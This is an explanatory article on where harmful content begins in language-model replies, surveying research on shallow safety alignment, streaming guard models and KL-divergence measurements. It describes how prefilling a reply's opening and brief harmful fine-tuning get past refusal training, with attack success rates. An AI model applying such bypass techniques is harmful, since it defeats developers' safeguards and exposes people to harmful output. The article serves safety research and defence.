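# Where harmful content begins in a language model's reply, and what that reveals about safety training

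## How a model writes a reply and learns to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage. Further training turns it into an aligned model, which answers questions helpfully and refuses requests for harmful material, such as instructions for a burglary. These refusals sometimes fail, and researchers who study the failures usually count how many replies contain something harmful. Fewer studies examine where in the reply the harmful part starts. Much of the evidence suggests that safety training mainly changes the first few words a model writes.

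### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most developers build their token list with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so ab becomes d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On a large body of English text, the procedure turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which the most common words each have their own token.

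Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a loop that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out step by step. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product:

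$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the reply's earlier tokens. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Baptista and colleagues explain that the model uses the same weights at every position. No separate part of the model handles the start of a reply, so training that changes the prediction at the first token could also change it at the two-hundredth, though whether it does has to be measured.

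A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the template that produces this sequence. The template marks each message with special tokens for its role (system, user or assistant) and ends with the assistant header, the special tokens that mark where the assistant's reply starts. The token y₁ is the first token after that header.

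The model cannot go back and cross anything out. Once a token is in the reply it becomes part of the input for everything that follows, just as the user's request is. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, make the dependence explicit by splitting a reply into an opening c and a continuation y:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

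An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Suppose a model opens its reply to a certain harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, and that replies with this kind of opening turn harmful 1% of the time, while replies with any other opening do so 90% of the time. When the model writes its own opening, it gives a harmful reply a little under 3% of the time (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0278). If someone supplies one of the other openings, the rate rises to 90% without any change to the model's weights.

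Prefilling means fixing the first k tokens of a reply in advance and having the model continue from them. It has harmless uses. Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78% by fixing just two tokens. They then tried short openings on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. When the opening was an apology, the base model refused safe and unsafe requests alike, and could refuse even a request about stopping a Python process. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful replies to 42.4% of the unsafe requests with one and 0.2% with the other.

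The word's meaning does not explain that gap. Wang and colleagues trace such effects to associations in the training data, where the word begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces that Olmo-3-7B was trained on late in pretraining. In their examples, the safer variant led the model to reason about the request before answering it. The effect's size probably varies a good deal between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same search found no opening that helped with mathematics.

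### How training teaches refusal

A base model tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named the president, added the dates in office and stopped.

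Base and aligned models differ more on harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two versions of Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, and the aligned model gave none. The aligned model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

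Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to produce such behaviour. Developers show the model a prompt together with the reply it ought to give, and adjust the weights so that each token of that reply becomes more probable after the ones before it. In symbols, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

averaged over many examples. The sum usually leaves out the prompt's own tokens, so that the model learns to write replies and does not learn to predict users' questions. To teach refusal, developers mix some harmful requests into the ordinary data and give each a refusal as its target. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on work by Bianchi and colleagues from 2023, reports that a share of about 5% is often enough for safe replies to some 95% of toxic prompts.

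These refusal sets can be very simple. The one in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) has 80 harmful requests, answered with eight short stock refusals in rotation, and 80 harmless instructions with normal answers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a baseline trained on about 700 harmful prompts for each category of harm, also with template refusals, and no harmless prompts. The resulting model passed safety tests that contained only harmful prompts, but it was unusable in practice because it also refused benign requests. Both sets were built for research, and commercial developers presumably use larger and more varied data.

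Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For a harmful request, the chosen reply is normally the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model that gives any reply a score r. They fit it so that the probability of the chosen reply beating the rejected one equals σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

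Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but skips the separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, π_ref, and measures how far the probability of a reply y has risen since then:

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

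Here β controls how close the new model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen reply's probability, relative to the frozen copy, rises by more than the rejected reply's. By the product formula, the logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The loss depends only on these totals, not on which tokens' probabilities change.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually concrete account of how such pairs are made. They built a small chat model at the Chinese video company Bilibili and compared chosen refusals written by people with ones the fine-tuned model wrote when instructed to refuse. They kept the model's own refusals because the model assigned low probability to the human ones, and training towards those made it refuse too often and forget other skills. In their example, which involves a request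 about a computer virus, both the human refusal and the model's decline in the first sentence.

Harmful replies for the rejected side of a preference pair can be hard to get. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety, drew its pairs from a fine-tuned version of Apertus-8B-Instruct. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair, because the model never complied with them and the project did not substitute harmful answers from another model. In a pipeline like this, preference training adds little exposure to harmful text beyond what SFT provided.

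In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using three methods: SFT, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a preference method called ORPO. The choice of method, and not only the data, changed how the models computed a refusal. Except in the reasoning variant, the training examples typically consist of a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal. Examples that start with harmful text and then break off are rare, and Qi and colleagues remark that it would be unnatural for a person to write one.

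### Judging the result

A jailbreak is a prompt that puts a harmful request into a form designed to get past refusal training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats it as a failure of invariance, in which the output moves away from refusal when the surface of the prompt changes but the harmful intent does not. Prefilling can also get past refusal training, but it acts on the reply and leaves the prompt unchanged. Researchers score both with the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that, under attack, get a reply a judge rates as harmful. Qi and colleagues call this percentage the harmfulness rate when there is no attack.

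The judge may be a person, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4, or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to label prompts or replies as harmful or safe. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces a guard model that labels whether a request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful. Guard models also work as filters in live systems. When tested as a filter, WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

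Detecting refusals takes more than searching for stock phrases. A detector that does only this scored 71.0 on one benchmark, against 92.8 for WildGuard, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. Judging whether a reply is harmful is harder still. Rao and colleagues had three people label each test item and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.72 on whether a reply refuses, but only 0.50 on whether it is harmful. Any judgement about the token at which a reply becomes harmful is therefore subject to some of the same disagreement.

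### Four shapes of reply

Replies to a harmful request come in four basic shapes, with bracketed placeholders standing in for the content:

- Refusal throughout: "I cannot help with that. [Reason.] [Offer of something harmless.]"
- Compliance throughout: "[Harmful content, from the first sentence to the last.]"
- Refusal then compliance: "I cannot help with that. [Warning.] [Harmful content.]"
- Compliance then refusal: "[Harmful content.] I should not continue with this. [Reason.]"

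Real replies can mix refusals, warnings and harmful content. The annotation guide by Rao and colleagues has nine categories, including one for answers with warnings or disclaimers. In such an answer, the harmful content may come late even though the model never refused. Under the guide, these answers count as compliance, and so do refusals followed by an answer. There is no separate category for replies that comply and then refuse, perhaps because models seldom produced them.

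A judge who counts any harmful text will mark three of the four shapes as successful attacks, so the ASR will not distinguish between them, although they seem to be rather different failures of training. If the whole reply is harmful, the model failed to refuse at the first token and then failed to stop at every later one. If the harm follows a refusal, the opening matches the training examples and the failure comes later. If the model breaks off a harmful reply partway, it is doing something that the usual training examples don't demonstrate.

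Even a clean refusal doesn't show which kind of model wrote it. A model that would stop at any point in a reply would produce one, and so, nearly always, would the model with the invented numbers, which has hardly any defence once the reply has a different opening. The two models differ only in how they continue after text that neither normally writes.

When harmful content starts late in a reply, the safety training might have worked for a while and then stopped working, or the model might only have written a long preamble. To tell these apart, one first has to locate where the harmful content starts.

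## Measuring where harm begins and how much of the reply it fills

Two numbers give a rough description of where the harm sits in a reply. Number the reply's tokens from 1 to n, and let H be the set of positions whose tokens supply the harmful content requested. The pivot position p is the earliest position in H, and the harmful payload share s is the fraction of the reply that H takes up:

$$p = \min H, \qquad s = \frac{|H|}{n}$$

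Dividing p by n gives the relative pivot, which makes short and long replies comparable. A reply with no harmful content has a share of 0 and no pivot. In any other reply the pivot puts a ceiling on the share, because only n − p + 1 tokens remain from the pivot onwards:

$$s \le \frac{n - p + 1}{n}$$

The share reaches the ceiling only if everything after the pivot is harmful too.

Neither number is a standard metric, and researchers who measure something similar use other names. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) calls the point where harm begins the onset. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the risk onset and divides it by the reply's length to get the relative pivot. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "first harmful token position". *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses "harmful payload" in a different sense, to mean the harmful request that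 researchers insert into a jailbreak template, which is part of the prompt rather than the reply.

Much of this work comes from people who build streaming guards, which are guard models that read a reply while the language model is still writing it and can cut it off. To train one, developers want examples that show where to cut the reply off, but most safety datasets only label the reply as a whole.

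### Finding the first harmful token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the most elaborate procedure, which turns whole-reply labels into token labels. It takes a reply already labelled harmful and cuts it after each token in turn, producing a series of prefixes. Several language models write continuations of each prefix, and a guard model judges every completed reply, including the prefix. A token passes this test if at least 85% of the replies completed from the prefix ending at that token are judged unsafe or "controversial", the team's label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

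On its own, this test would often put the pivot too early. Suppose a reply runs "Sure. [Restatement of the request.] [First harmful step.]" and 90% of the continuations from "Sure" turn harmful. "Sure" would pass the test, although it isn't harmful. The Qwen Team therefore added a second test, in which a large language model reads only the prefix and judges whether it is already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests is the pivot. In the example, the pivot would fall somewhere in the first harmful step.

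The second test probably mostly determines where harm is found to begin. Once a prefix contains harmful content, so does every reply completed from it, and the guard model should reject nearly all of them whatever the continuation adds. The continuations then mainly protect against a judge that flags harm too early, and they take a lot of computation. With ten continuations per prefix, for example, a 400-token reply would need 4,000 continuations, each with its own verdict.

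Lenin and colleagues used a method that needed fewer resources for their main set of training replies. A judge model quoted the first passage that made the reply unsafe, and software located the quotation in the text. If two judges disagreed, the reply did not count in training. For a later set, they had a model generate the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began.

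*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, locates the start of harm by sentence rather than by token. A language model checks the reply's first sentence, then the first two, and so on, stopping at the first stretch it classifies as unsafe. The pivot is the start of the last sentence added. The lab preferred sentences because harm often arises from a combination of words and their context, so a single token may have no stable label.

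People also have trouble labeling single tokens. The Qwen Team wanted human labels to test its streaming guard, but expected annotators to disagree about individual tokens, so it asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence. It then dropped the replies with inconsistent annotations, leaving 813. In almost 86% of those, the guard's first alarm fell inside the sentence the annotators had chosen.

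A pivot position is therefore accurate only to about a sentence, even when it looks like an exact count. Sentences in one large collection of harmful replies average about 20 words, while the refusals that Qi and colleagues counted in Llama-2 were recognisable from their first two words. If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, its effect could end well within that margin of error.

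### Labelling every token

Measuring the payload share requires a label for every token, not just the position of the first harmful one. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, produced such labels to train a guard they call a streaming content monitor. In their appendix, they mention four labelling methods but describe and score only three.

| Method | Which tokens count as harmful | Precision on harmful replies | Recall on harmful replies | Macro F1 |
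|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood difference | Those to which an aligned model and an uncensored version of it assign very different probabilities (a gap of 0.5) | 81.8 | 99.2 | 89.9 |
| Deletion | Those that GPT-4o-mini removes when told to make the reply harmless by deletion alone | 92.8 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Parts of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in any sentence that a language model marks as harmful | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

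Precision is the percentage of alarms that were right, and recall is the percentage of harmful replies caught. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies. Each score is for a small monitor trained on one set of labels, and appears to measure how well that monitor sorts whole replies into harmful and harmless. A monitor could therefore score well even if the labels it learned from were in the wrong places. Li, Sheng and colleagues also inspected the labels by hand, and rejected the likelihood and deletion methods as unreasonable.

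The likelihood method has another drawback for anyone studying safety training. It marks the tokens on which an aligned and an uncensored model disagree, which are roughly the tokens that safety training affected. If most of those tokens are at the start of the reply, most of the marks will be there too, wherever the harmful content is.

The parts-of-speech method performed best, and Li, Sheng and colleagues used it to build FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with replies. Because the method marks every content word in a harmful sentence, its word labels locate harm no more precisely than the sentence labels do. *SingProbe Technical Report* also reports substantial noise in FineHarm's word labels, which the lab found when it checked them by hand.

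Even so, FineHarm offers something close to a published payload share. Among its 12,677 harmful replies to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words are labeled harmful. The word figure underestimates the share because prepositions and other function words are never labeled harmful. If harmful sentences are of average length, about 71% of their words are labeled (32.8 / 46.0), so a reply that was harmful throughout would score only about 0.7 rather than 1. The sentence figure is probably the better guide. By that measure, somewhat more than half of a typical harmful reply in FineHarm is not harmful in itself.

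The labels used to train other streaming guards can't be used to measure what share of a reply is harmful. In the Qwen Team's data, every token after the boundary takes the label of the whole reply, and Lenin and colleagues treat everything from the onset onwards as unsafe. This makes sense for a guard, which should have stopped the reply by then. But it counts even a closing warning as harm, so the measured share would always be the maximum possible for that onset.

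Another way to find the pivot is to use a trained guard's first alarm. To test this, Fang and colleagues had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 replies, chosen because the harmful parts were easy to locate, and compared the first mark with each guard's first alarm. The Qwen Team's 8B streaming guard and the monitor by Li, Sheng and colleagues both tended to raise the alarm too early. Fang and colleagues' own guard, which needs no token labels, came closer to the human marks. They had an interest in their guard doing better, but Lenin and colleagues also found early alarms in a guard of their own. On replies that turned harmful partway, the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 raised its first alarm a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

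Lenin and colleagues traced the fault with 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful midway and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply. If the guard had been classifying the replies, even badly, it should sometimes have done so, so they concluded that it was classifying the prompt. That worked in training because nearly every harmful reply in the training data was harmful from the first token.

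### Two opposite findings about where harm starts

Of the 144,721 unsafe replies in the main training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 141,599 (97.8%) are harmful from the first token. Li, Wu and colleagues report nearly the reverse. They used Kimi-K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, to find the first harmful word in each reply. It was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of the replies, and came later in most of them.

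*Kelp* doesn't give the number of replies behind this distribution or name their source. They most likely come from StreamGuardBench, which Li, Wu and colleagues built for the same paper. It has 268,000 prompt-reply pairs, with prompts from four safety datasets and replies from ten openly available models. Kimi-K2's judgments of whole replies matched human labels 97% of the time on one of those datasets. The paper gives no such figure for finding the first harmful word, which is a harder task.

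Kelp is a streaming guard whose training treats the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless by default. Li, Wu and colleagues used the range from 0 to 9 to check that this assumption was reasonable. The result supports the assumption, but it does little to show whether harm typically starts at word 15 or word 500.

Part of the disagreement with *HaloGuard 2.0* must come from which models generated the replies. Lenin and colleagues got their harmful answers from models with reduced safety tuning, which tend to start answering at once. StreamGuardBench uses ordinary instruction-tuned models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Kelp*'s example of a harmful reply, Qwen3-8B begins with an ethical disclaimer and a hypothetical framing, and gives concrete procedures only later.

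The counting rules differ as well. If a reply opens "To do this you will first need [harmful item]", a judge asked to quote the harmful passage may well start at "To", which puts the pivot at token 1. A judge asked for the first harmful word would pick the bracketed item, which is the eighth word, and a slightly longer lead-in would push it past the tenth. The same reply could therefore count as harmful from the start under one rule and as opening harmlessly under the other. Neither paper applies both rules to the same replies, so it is unclear how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

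According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe replies in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start, but in FineHarm, harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the reply. Quoting any of these figures as the typical point where a reply turns harmful would be unwise without saying which models wrote the replies and who labeled them.

### What a late start can mean

If the Kelp figure holds for aligned models in general, harmful replies tend to begin harmlessly, so a reply that turns harmful at token 60 is not evidence that safety training held back the harmful content for 59 tokens. Those tokens may just be a heading and a restatement of the question.

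When harmful content starts late in a reply, the delay may have little to do with safety. In one FineHarm example, the user lists four requests, and the model sorts some numbers, writes a poem about the ocean, gives instructions for a crime and finishes with a recipe for an omelette. The harmful content starts after the poem because the user put the criminal request third. If the user had put it first, the harmful content would have started much earlier, with the same model and the same training.

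It would help to compare harmful answers with the model's answers to harmless how-to questions. If the harmless answers also take 50 words to reach the first useful step, safety training isn't needed to explain why a harmful answer turns to harmful content around word 50. If harmful answers take much longer, something else probably contributes to the delay, though it could still be a habit of adding disclaimers. We might learn more from the model's next-token probabilities than from the text alone.

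A selection effect can also make average pivots misleading. Only replies that turn harmful have a pivot, so training that prevents some harmful replies also changes which ones enter the average. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies, 90 of them harmful from token 1 and 10 from token 100. The mean pivot is 10.9. If training then turns 89 of the 90 immediate answers into refusals from the first token and leaves the other replies unchanged, 11 harmful replies remain, with a mean pivot of 91. The higher mean makes the safety training seem much deeper, even though it only changed whether the model refuses at the first token.

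The pivot is still useful, but a comparison of pivots between two models needs to include the number of harmful replies from each, and ideally use the same requests for both.

### Two replies of 400 tokens

Two invented replies show how the measures relate. Reply A refuses for 40 tokens, then gives harmful content for the remaining 360. Reply B is harmless for 300 tokens and harmful for the next 40, then ends with 60 tokens of caution.

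| | Pivot position | Relative pivot | Harmful payload share | Share if everything after the pivot counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 41 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reply B | 301 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The last column uses the streaming guards' labelling rule. Reply A's share stays the same, but reply B's becomes two and a half times as large, because this rule counts the 60 tokens of caution as harm.

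Reply B may be more dangerous than reply A, even though it looks much milder on either version of the share. Reply A's 360 tokens could be vague, wrong, or no more than anyone would find in a news report, while reply B's 40 could contain the one correct detail that a person was missing. That person would still have the detail despite the cautions that follow it. Similarly, the grading instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a benchmark for judging replies to jailbreaks, tell graders to disregard disclaimers unless they affect the content and to watch for subtle factual errors, so an error in reply A would count for more than its length.

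The share can also change while the harm stays the same. If reply B began with another 400 harmless tokens, its pivot would move to 701 and its share would halve to 0.05, but it would still contain the same 40 harmful tokens. A model that only became more long-winded would therefore seem safer on both measures.

Very short answers cause the opposite problem. A harmful reply of three tokens has a pivot of 1 and a share of 1.00, the worst possible values, whether what it discloses is serious or trivial. Lenin and colleagues made sure their guard could react to replies this short, because alarm rules that average over a long stretch of text miss them.

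Severity therefore needs its own grade. The Qwen Team's three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe) are a crude version of one, based on what the reply contains and not on how much of it is harmful. Reporting such a grade alongside the pivot and the share would at least keep reply B from looking like the milder case.

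## Evidence that safety training changes mainly the first tokens

Researchers can see where safety training has changed a model by giving the base model and its aligned version the same text and comparing the probabilities each assigns to the next token. This comparison can show changes that are missing from a finished reply, which contains only the tokens the model picked. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 and introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes these probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. Their evidence comes from two small, older models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, so later tests on newer models are important.

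Others had already noticed that alignment seemed superficial. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that alignment mostly teaches a model the format in which to talk to users. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that the differences between base and aligned models fade as the text gets longer. They mainly asked whether fine-tuning was necessary, since examples in the prompt might do about as well, and didn't focus on safety. Qi and colleagues linked the same fading to refusals and to the ways people get around them. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they add that shallow alignment explains several, but not all, of the weaknesses of aligned models.

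*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formally defines a model as shallowly aligned if it is well aligned over the first few tokens of a reply and safety training has left its predictions for late tokens close to the base model's. The second condition is not enough on its own, because a base model with no safety training trivially meets it.

### A refusal opening makes a base model look safe

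Aligned models open their refusals in very few ways. Llama-2 uses "I cannot" and "I apologize", and an aligned version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its replies to the same harmful instructions with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues tested the effect of these openings on their own by giving each base model a refusal opening and letting it write the rest.

| Supplied opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
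|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, base Gemma gave fewer harmful replies than aligned Gemma did with no opening supplied (2.1%). This is probably because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, a pattern that a base model learns from ordinary writing. "I apologize" probably reduces harmful replies less than the longer version because almost anything can follow an apology.

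The scoring method may make these results look slightly stronger than they are. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a rambling or partly useful answer after a refusal opening would have counted as safe.

Qi and colleagues call the effect a shortcut because training that only made refusal openings more probable would be nearly enough to make a model pass safety tests. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but not that developers' training works this way. An aligned model that opens with a stock refusal could also have changed at every later position.

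Wang and colleagues found similarly large effects when they tried openings on the newer base model Olmo-3-7B. The model gave harmful replies to 27.3% of the unsafe requests with no opening, 42.4% with one of the two nearly identical openings, and 0.2% with the other. On two Qwen3 base models, an apology again produced refusals, but the opening that had made Olmo safer made the Qwen models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

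Olmo's base model also refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests with no opening supplied. Wang and colleagues found stock refusals in both its pretraining data and the data from a later stage of base training. Newer base models are therefore a less clean baseline than Llama-2. If a base model has already learned to refuse some requests, comparing it with its aligned version measures only what the later training added.

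### Comparing predictions position by position

To find out whether aligned models use the shortcut, Qi and colleagues needed harmful text for both versions of a model to read. They took the 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. They then gave both versions an instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer, and recorded the probabilities for token k. With p for the aligned model's probabilities and q for the base model's, the KL divergence at that position is

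$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. If the two models make the same predictions, the divergence is zero.

An invented example with only two outcomes, refuse and comply, shows the scale. Suppose that at the first position the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, and the base model 0.10 and 0.90. Then

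$$0.96 \ln\frac{0.96}{0.10} + 0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.90} \approx 2.17 - 0.12 = 2.05$$

Further into the harmful answer, suppose the aligned model gives 0.50 and 0.50, and the base model 0.55 and 0.45:

$$0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.55} + 0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.45} \approx -0.048 + 0.053 = 0.005$$

The divergence at the first position is about 400 times as large. Qi and colleagues found much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later on in both model families. They concluded that most of the change made by safety training was at the start of the reply.

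Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a milder version of the pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence began at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. If these values are in nats, as is usual, 0.5 is still a substantial difference. If the only outcomes were refusing and complying, it would be about the divergence between an aligned model that refuses half the time and a base model that refuses a tenth of the time.

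However, a real vocabulary has far more than two outcomes, and much of the divergence may be unrelated to refusing. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. Suppose both models are certain to comply, but the aligned model starts the next line with a bullet point 90% of the time and a number 10% of the time, while the base model does the reverse. The models don't differ in safety here, yet the divergence is about 1.76 nats, nearly as much as at the first position in the refusal example.

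The same problem affects the peak at the start. Llama-2's aligned version differs from its base version because of all its later training, which also taught it how to greet a user and lay out an answer. Wang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using replies that the trained versions had written. The divergence peaked within the first two positions and stayed small after that. So a peak at the start is not unique to safety training, though on harmful requests the change from complying to refusing surely accounts for a good part of it.

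Low divergence at later positions can be misleading too, because small differences add up over a long reply. Suppose an aligned model reading harmful text has a 1% chance of breaking off at each token, and the base model a 0.1% chance. The divergence at each position is only about 0.014 nats, which would look almost flat on a graph, but over 200 tokens the aligned model would break off 87% of the time and the base model 18%. Ruling this out requires letting the model continue from harmful text. When Qi and colleagues did so, the aligned models gave harmful replies more than half the time once enough of the answer had been supplied.

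Other kinds of training distribute the divergence differently across the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before deciding whether to answer. Its divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token where the model stated its decision, and then faded. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a model trained to reason about safety differed strongly from its base model throughout its output on safety data, but very little on general data. So the peak can move or broaden, and its usual position at the first token probably depends largely on how developers usually teach refusal.

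### An improbable reply with a probable continuation

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first probability is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never starts the harmful reply itself but would always complete it if the first token were supplied.

The same is true with less extreme numbers. Suppose a base model has a 0.9 probability of writing the first token of a harmful reply and, given that token, a 0.9 probability of writing the rest, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.81. One developer's training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. Another developer's training lowers both to 0.03. The harmful reply now has a probability of 0.0009 in both models, so they would get the same score on any test in which they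 write their own openings. If someone supplies the first token, the first model completes the harmful reply 90% of the time and the second does so 3% of the time.

Qi and colleagues define safety alignment as deep if the model is unlikely to continue a harmful reply after any number of harmful tokens, or at least after a large number. The KL measurements suggest that Llama-2 and Gemma were closer to the first developer's model.

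### How quickly fine-tuning removes refusals

If refusals depend on a few tokens, a little more training might remove them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Each gradient step (one adjustment of the weights) used at most 64 of these examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

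Tokens that the model finds improbable add more to the fine-tuning loss. For example, a harmful opening with a probability of 4% adds 3.2, while a later token with a probability of 50% adds 0.7. In the experiment, the first few tokens had by far the highest losses and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions moved furthest from the original at these positions.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, the aligned model was already much better at predicting the middle of a harmful answer than the beginning. This lower loss at later positions is evidence of shallow alignment.

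Fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect, though a weaker one. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two ordinary tasks, summarising conversations and writing database queries. Aligned models tend to begin with a cheerful stock phrase, but the answers in these datasets start directly with the content, so the first tokens again had the largest gradients. After ten steps, the ASR had reached 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. After more than 600 steps, it had risen only to 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the large changes to ordinary openings also disturbed the refusal openings.

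In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the total probability that five newer models that can write code gave to 22 refusal openings when responding to harmful requests. This total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across the models before harmful fine-tuning, and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. Over the same training, the average ASR on three sets of harmful coding requests rose from 52.0% to 95.1%. Refusal openings and refusals became rare together, as one would expect if the openings matter. But training that changed the whole reply would also make refusal openings rarer, so a causal test has to keep the opening fixed.

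### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues ran such a test. They changed the fine-tuning loss so that each position t has its own setting β_t, which controls how far the model may move from the original aligned version there:

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning except that each token has a weight:

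$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

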